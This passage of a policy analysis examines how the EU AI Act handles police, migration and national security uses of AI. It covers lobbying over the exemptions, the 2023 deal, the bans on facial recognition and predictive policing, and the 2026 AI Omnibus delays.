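The Commission's draft exempted AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In late 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, proposed adding national security to the exemption. The justification, quoted in the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, was that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility" of each member state. In November 2022 France's ambassador told colleagues that the exclusion of security and defence must be kept "at all costs", according to minutes obtained by Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann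 (2025, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*). Eight other countries, including Italy, Sweden and Hungary, later supported the French position.

ECNL mainly feared that a government could bring back a banned system by saying it served national security. The paper also argued that nobody can tell in advance which systems serve only that purpose, because the same tool may help investigate a drug gang and later a bomb threat. Its example was Pegasus, spyware nominally meant for national security that authorities allegedly also used in ordinary law enforcement. ECNL wanted governments to show that each exemption was necessary and proportionate, and to remain bound by other EU law, but it did not ask for intelligence services to follow every rule in the Act.

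ECNL added that the Act would not interfere with security policy, because its requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, were basic. That is true of the requirements for high-risk systems, but a ban on live facial recognition would limit what an intelligence service can do, so governments had reason to see this as a question of power.

PI did not endorse ECNL's paper, but the September letter contained the same objection to a blanket exemption. PI and 14 other groups repeated the objection in a letter to the Council on 29 November 2023, a week before the last round of talks. They called the exemption an "unjustifiably broad loophole" that authorities could also claim for policing and border management (Amnesty International, *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act*, 2023).

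### What PI's own court case decided

PI had already won a case against the British government over Article 4(2). The case, C-623/17, concerned intelligence agencies that collected communications data in bulk from phone and internet companies. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. Britain argued that EU law did not apply because the purpose was national security.

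The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in October 2020. EU Law Analysis (2020) explains that the e-Privacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, excludes activities of the state but regulates communications companies. It therefore applies when a company processes data by handing it over on a government's orders. The Court ruled that a state may not require companies to pass everyone's data indiscriminately to its intelligence agencies, even for national security. In La Quadrature du Net, a French and Belgian case decided the same day, it confirmed that a state does not escape EU law just by acting to protect national security. But it allowed states more in that case, including some bulk retention of data during a serious threat.

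Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the Act's exemption conflicts with these rulings. The Court treated national security as outside EU law only where the state acts entirely by itself. The Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers private companies working for the state.

PI's case partly supports the critics. It refutes the claim that Article 4(2) gave the EU no choice, since the Court applied an EU law to private companies even though they were serving national security. But the judges were interpreting a directive that already covered those companies. They did not say that the EU must regulate every company that works for an intelligence service, and the legislators chose to exclude this work from the AI Act. It is therefore much less certain that the exemption is unlawful. The case would also help little against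 an agency that built its own system and ran it on data it had collected itself.

The exemption is narrower in practice than it looks. It covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a system that police also use for ordinary crime has to comply. Data protection law still applies when an agency gets personal data from private companies. Vogiatzoglou thinks the exemption may turn out to be more of a "power play" than a working rule, and doubts that many suppliers would find it profitable to build a separate version for intelligence services. But a company can evidently make a business of selling to security agencies, as with Pegasus.

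Deciding what counts as national security is harder. The Court distinguishes serious threats that are present or foreseeable from the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder. A supplier cannot apply that test when it puts a product on the market, and each government will at first apply it to its own actions.

### Police lobbying and the governments' reasons

Police forces were lobbying too. In May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly asked for exemptions. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* describes a less visible effort by the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers from the member states and linked to the innovation lab at Europol, the EU's police agency. According to a document Statewatch obtained, the board's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position", including on the definition of AI, remote biometrics,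 fingerprinting and the duty to publish which AI systems police use.

The board was describing its own success and may have exaggerated it, and governments may have wanted these changes anyway. Still, the claim is consistent with the Council's text, which exempted police from public registration. Statewatch accepts that lobbying by police is unsurprising, but objects that EU law-making is so opaque that the public had almost no way of knowing about the lobbying.

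The minutes obtained by Maggiore and colleagues show that Spain, which chaired the Council in late 2023 and already used predictive policing, called it "an important tool" for law enforcement. Ireland, Finland and the Czech Republic also opposed a complete ban. Denmark thought any ban on emotion recognition should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. Greece, where many migrants enter the EU, wanted prisons and border zones explicitly excluded from the ban on live facial recognition. However, EDRi reported that Germany and Austria had openly disagreed with the Council's position on biometric surveillance.

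France gave the most specific reasons. It wanted police to be able to search for someone by a badge or accessory expressing a religious or political belief, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Police do need this in some investigations, but an exception limited to named suspects could have met that need. France also warned that strict rules might drive companies to regions where fundamental rights "did not play a role". That argument is weaker, because the Act applies to systems sold in the EU wherever the supplier is based.

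### The deal of December 2023

The final trilogue opened on 6 December 2023. Spain wanted to finish before the European elections in June 2024 and before Hungary began chairing the Council that July. Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short* reports 37 hours of negotiations that week. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that the talks reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning, when everyone was exhausted from a night of bargaining. On 8 December, while the talks continued, 70 civil society groups and 34 experts appealed to the negotiators not to "trade away our rights", in a statement published in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023).

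The negotiators reached a deal that Friday, and Parliament gave up much of what it had voted for in June. Police could use live facial recognition in public after all, with approval from an independent authority. The deal cut the list of crimes for which they could search for suspects from the 32 in the Commission's draft to 16, although eight governments had wanted a longer list. The ban on emotion recognition still covered workplaces and education but no longer covered police or border authorities. Risk profiling of migrants and forecasts used to stop migration stayed legal, as in Parliament's text.

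The Council also got its national security exemption. A source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it." The two sides compromised on predictive policing. According to Fair Trials, the deal banned some predictions about individuals based on their personality traits or characteristics, but did not ban the place-based systems that police forces across Europe use. The full text was not yet public, and Fair Trials warned that it might contain further exemptions.

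## 2024 to 2026: the verdict on the final text and what followed

The European Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition condemned it the same day in a statement, EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, which PI signed and published on its website. The coalition accused lawmakers of creating "a separate legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities, with weaker protection for the people they watch. It also objected that European companies could still export systems that the Act bans in the EU.

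A longer assessment, AlgorithmWatch's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), followed on 3 April. In it, eleven campaigners from nine organisations, none of them from PI, compared the text with what the wider AI Act coalition had asked for. They thanked the whole coalition for its work, but of the two assessments, PI signed only the March statement.

The April assessment also listed some gains. Its contributors said they had persuaded lawmakers to make public authorities register the high-risk systems they use and assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. High-risk systems must also be accessible to people with disabilities. People affected by these systems can complain to a regulator and, in some cases, ask for an explanation of a decision.

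The duty to assess systems before using them is close to what PI had wanted from the Commission in the aid cases. An authority must list the risks and say what it will do if they materialise, but the contributors found no explicit duty to decide whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them. An authority could apparently identify a serious danger, record it and still use the system. Negotiators had also dropped a requirement to consult outsiders.

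### What the Act allows the police to do

Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent attacks and trace suspects. These exceptions, as they appear in the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are close to those in the Commission's draft. But a suspect's crime must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. The list of 16 offences in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also leaves out fraud, product piracy and helping people to enter a country illegally.

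Police must also complete a fundamental rights assessment and register the system. They still need independent approval for each use, and in an emergency they now have to apply for it within 24 hours. If the application fails, they must stop and delete everything they collected.

AlgorithmWatch and the other contributors objected that this "paves the way" to legalising live facial recognition in the EU for the first time. The Act itself gives police no new power, because each country still has to pass its own law. But a government that wants one now has an EU-approved model, the "blueprint" Reclaim Your Face had warned about.

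The rules on searches of recordings are looser. Under *Article 26* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person need approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They don't need it for the "initial identification" of a suspect from facts linked to the crime. So officers can run a picture of an unknown shoplifter through a database without approval, but they need it once they know whom they want and start searching other footage for that person. These restrictions go further than the Commission proposed but fall far short of the ban the coalition wanted, since identifying unknown people is a large part of what police use these searches for.

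The Act also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. The April assessment called these safeguards easy to circumvent and argued that they set a lower threshold than existing data protection law, because suspicion of any crime would be enough. The criticism of the threshold is fair, but the Act leaves police data protection rules in force, so a search must satisfy both.

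The Act bans predictive policing systems that forecast whether a person will commit a crime "based solely" on personality traits or on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, gives nationality, place of birth, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that should not be enough on their own. The ban does not cover software that helps an officer assess whether someone was involved in a crime when verifiable facts already point to them.

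The ban applies only to systems that rely "solely" on profiling, so a supplier could add evidence from past offences to a score and argue that the system is now high-risk but legal. The courts will have to decide how much evidence is enough. Even so, the ban covers roughly the cases where the objection to predictive policing was strongest, in which police score people who have done nothing. It does not cover software that forecasts where crimes will happen without profiling anyone.

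The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. Police and border authorities can still use the technology, including as a "lie detector", though the Act classes it as high-risk. This is the clearest example of the double standard the coalition complained about. An employer may not use software to guess whether a worker is angry, but an asylum officer may use similar software on someone whose safety depends on the interview.

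The April assessment gave biometric categorisation as another example, but it misdescribed the law on this point. Article 5 bans software that uses biometric data to infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation in any setting, not only at work or in schools. The ban has an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement, so the criticism holds for the police but not for a migration office that is only processing an asylum claim. However, the list of forbidden inferences does not mention nationality.

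### What the Act does about migration

Privacy International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* had summarized the open letter of December 2022 in four demands: ban the worst uses of AI in migration, classify more systems as high-risk, include the EU's own databases in the Act, and make the authorities' use of AI transparent.

The first demand failed almost completely, as the Act contains no ban specific to migration. The second partly succeeded. The high-risk list includes lie detectors, tools that assess whether a traveller poses a security or migration risk, software that helps officials examine asylum and visa applications, and systems that detect or identify people in border control. But it omits migration forecasting tools, which Parliament had voted to include, so forecasts used to stop people from reaching the EU face none of the high-risk requirements.

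Article 6 also lets a supplier decide that its system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. AlgorithmWatch warned that this would lead to "free and deregulated procurement" of surveillance for police and borders. However, the Act does not allow this for any listed system that profiles people, so suppliers cannot use it to exempt the risk scores that the coalition most objected to.

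The result on databases was better than the coalition's criticism suggests. AI in the EU's large-scale IT systems has until 31 December 2030 to comply if it is in service before 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*. The April assessment objected that this gave authorities years to normalise surveillance, but the Commission's draft had set no deadline for existing AI in these systems. The prohibitions already apply to the databases, whatever happens with the other rules.

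Transparency was the coalition's clearest defeat. The Act requires authorities to register high-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control. But according to the European Commission's *Article 49*, they do so in a "secure non-public section" of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national regulators can see. The entries are also shorter than those for other systems. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the information that suppliers and authorities in these fields can leave out, including a description of the data a system uses and how it works. They also don't have to register summaries of their fundamental rights assessments.

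Police have a case for some secrecy, but that case does not explain why the public cannot be told that a migration office uses software to assess visa applications.

### One camera under three sets of rules

A hypothetical live facial recognition camera in a town on the EU's external border illustrates the differences.

If the local police use live facial recognition in the main square, the ban applies unless their country has passed a law allowing it and they use it for one of the permitted purposes. A court or independent authority must approve the place, the period and the people they are looking for. The Act allows the system "only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual", so a general watchlist of people with outstanding warrants, like those behind many of the London arrests, would be hard to justify.

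Now suppose border guards move the camera from the square to a crossing point. The ban no longer applies, because it covers only "publicly accessible" spaces and a recital in the Act excludes border control from them. The guards don't need a court's approval under the Act, and they can use a much broader watchlist. Because the camera is a high-risk system, they must eventually assess it, oversee it and enter it in the non-public register. Data protection law still limits what they can do with the images.

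According to AlgorithmWatch's *The Seamless Surveillance Machine* (2026), the EU wants to develop "biometrics on the move", which would check people as they walk through a border without stopping. AlgorithmWatch fears "invisible but pervasive mass surveillance" of both migrants and ordinary travellers.

Finally, the Act would not apply if an intelligence service took over the camera in the square and used it only to look for foreign spies. The service would need no authorising law or court approval under Article 5, no fundamental rights assessment and no entry in any part of the database. A private company running the camera for the service would also be exempt. Any limits would have to come from national law and human rights law.

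If the service then started using the camera to find drug dealers for the police, that use would no longer be exclusively for national security, and the ban would apply again.

### How far the criticism holds

The camera example supports the coalition's charge that the national security exemption is a blanket exemption. It removes the Act's bans as well as its paperwork, and nobody has to show that a particular threat is serious or that the exemption is necessary in that case. The April assessment also pointed out that the Act sets up no clear national procedure for checking whether a government's national security claim is genuine. This is probably the most serious flaw, because intelligence services usually keep their reasons secret.

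But Article 2(3) exempts a system "where and in so far" as its purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security. The exemption depends on the use rather than the agency, so the charge is overstated if it means that intelligence agencies, or anyone who invokes security, can ignore the Act. The April assessment's description of national security as "largely a digital rights-free zone" is also overstated, since the European Convention on Human Rights still binds intelligence services.

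The wider accusation of a separate, weaker regime holds for emotion recognition and registration, but not for live facial recognition, where the Act restricts the police more than anyone else. The ban does not cover a supermarket that scans its customers' faces, although data protection law may well forbid the scanning.

The export complaint is accurate, because European companies can still profit abroad from practices that the EU considers unacceptable. Article 5 bans placing a prohibited system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and the Act defines the first two as happening in the Union. A company in Paris that sells software for reading pupils' emotions to schools on another continent does neither. The rules for high-risk systems have the same gap, so an exporter need not test or document a product that no one will use in the EU. The EU's export rules, which Omanovic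 had tried to strengthen in 2016, require licences for some surveillance technology but do not include the AI Act's bans.

Campaigners sounded less severe by the summer. When the Act came into force on 1 August 2024, EDRi called it a "modest step" with "some silver linings", and its guide for activists described an "in-principle ban" on live mass surveillance. These milder verdicts are compatible with the harsher ones because they compare the Act with different things. The Act falls well short of the coalition's demands and of Parliament's June 2023 position, but it is stricter than the Commission's 2021 draft on facial recognition, predictive policing and the migration databases.

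### The bans take effect

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission had to produce guidelines on interpreting them before then. Its consultation closed on 11 December 2024, and in January the AI Act coalition and #ProtectNotSurveil responded with a joint statement, EDRi's *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation* reports that PI signed it.

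The groups mainly wanted the Commission to read the bans broadly. They asked it to use EU human rights law to guide its interpretation and, according to Statewatch's *Human rights must be central guiding basis for new AI guidelines*, to consider every system "within the wider context of discrimination, racism, and prejudice". They also criticised how the Commission ran the consultation.

Their most specific request was about where to draw the line between live identification and searches of recordings. The final text treats searches after a short delay as live, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. But it does not define "significant delay", a term the EU's data protection authorities had questioned in 2021. The groups still wanted to ban both kinds of search. ARTICLE 19's *Human rights must be at the heart of the upcoming Commission guidelines* records their fallback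 request that at least 24 hours pass before a search stopped counting as live. This would have brought same-day searches of protest footage under the much stricter rules for live identification.

The guidelines the Commission published in February 2025 support the campaigners on one important point. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission wants the exclusions from the Act, including national security, to be read narrowly. But the guidelines are not binding. The Commission's accompanying announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively.

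National regulators enforce the Act and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice. Public authorities may face lower fines, because the Act lets each country decide whether and how much to fine them. A government could exempt its police from fines altogether, and anyone they scanned illegally would then have to rely on a complaint or a court case.

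### The AI Omnibus

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Fathallah (2026) recounts in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI* that on 19 November 2025 the Commission presented a package to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part in May 2026. The result, known as the AI Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026.

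It left the original bans on biometrics and predictive policing unchanged. From 2 December 2026, it also banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. For policing and migration, it mainly delayed when rules would apply.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, including live facial recognition by police | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
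| High-risk rules for biometrics, policing and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems already in use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged, but covers more systems |
| Existing AI in large-scale EU IT systems | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into line with the Act, and the Omnibus moved the cut-off for counting as already in use from August 2026 to December 2027. Under the original Act, a new facial recognition search tool that police started using in early 2027 would have had to comply immediately. Now the police and the supplier have more than three years, unless they significantly change the tool's design before then.

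The delay also affects the requirement that police get approval to search recorded footage for a suspect. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives 2 December 2027 as the date it begins to apply. In December 2026, police in the EU therefore do not yet need this approval under the AI Act, although national law may require it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) justifies the changes by the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance. These delays are a good reason to give suppliers more time for testing and documentation. Lawmakers could have done that without also postponing approval for searches of recordings, which the delays do little to justify because approval requires a judge or an official but no technical standard.

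EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine organisations, urged members of Parliament to reject the whole law. The nine had helped defeat a Commission proposal to end the registration of systems that suppliers decide are not high-risk. But the final text removed the supplier's reasons from the public entry, so outsiders will find it harder to challenge the decision. Suppliers to police and migration authorities were already exempt from registering their reasons, even in the non-public section.

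Two other changes matter for policing and borders. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, will have to get documents about high-risk systems through the market regulators instead of demanding them directly under the Act. The nine groups expected this to slow investigations of police and migration authorities. Authorities can also reuse parts of a data protection assessment in their fundamental rights assessment. This avoids duplication, but a data protection assessment may contain little about whether a system leads to wrongful arrests or stops people from claiming asylum.

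The groups also complained that lawmakers had added new bans without closing the gaps on emotion recognition and exports. The complaint has some merit, because the Omnibus showed that the EU could extend Article 5 quickly when enough governments wanted to.

PI was not one of the nine organisations, EDRi and its partners, that called for the law to be rejected, and it appears to have published no position on the Omnibus. Its earlier statements suggest that it would oppose delaying safeguards on surveillance.
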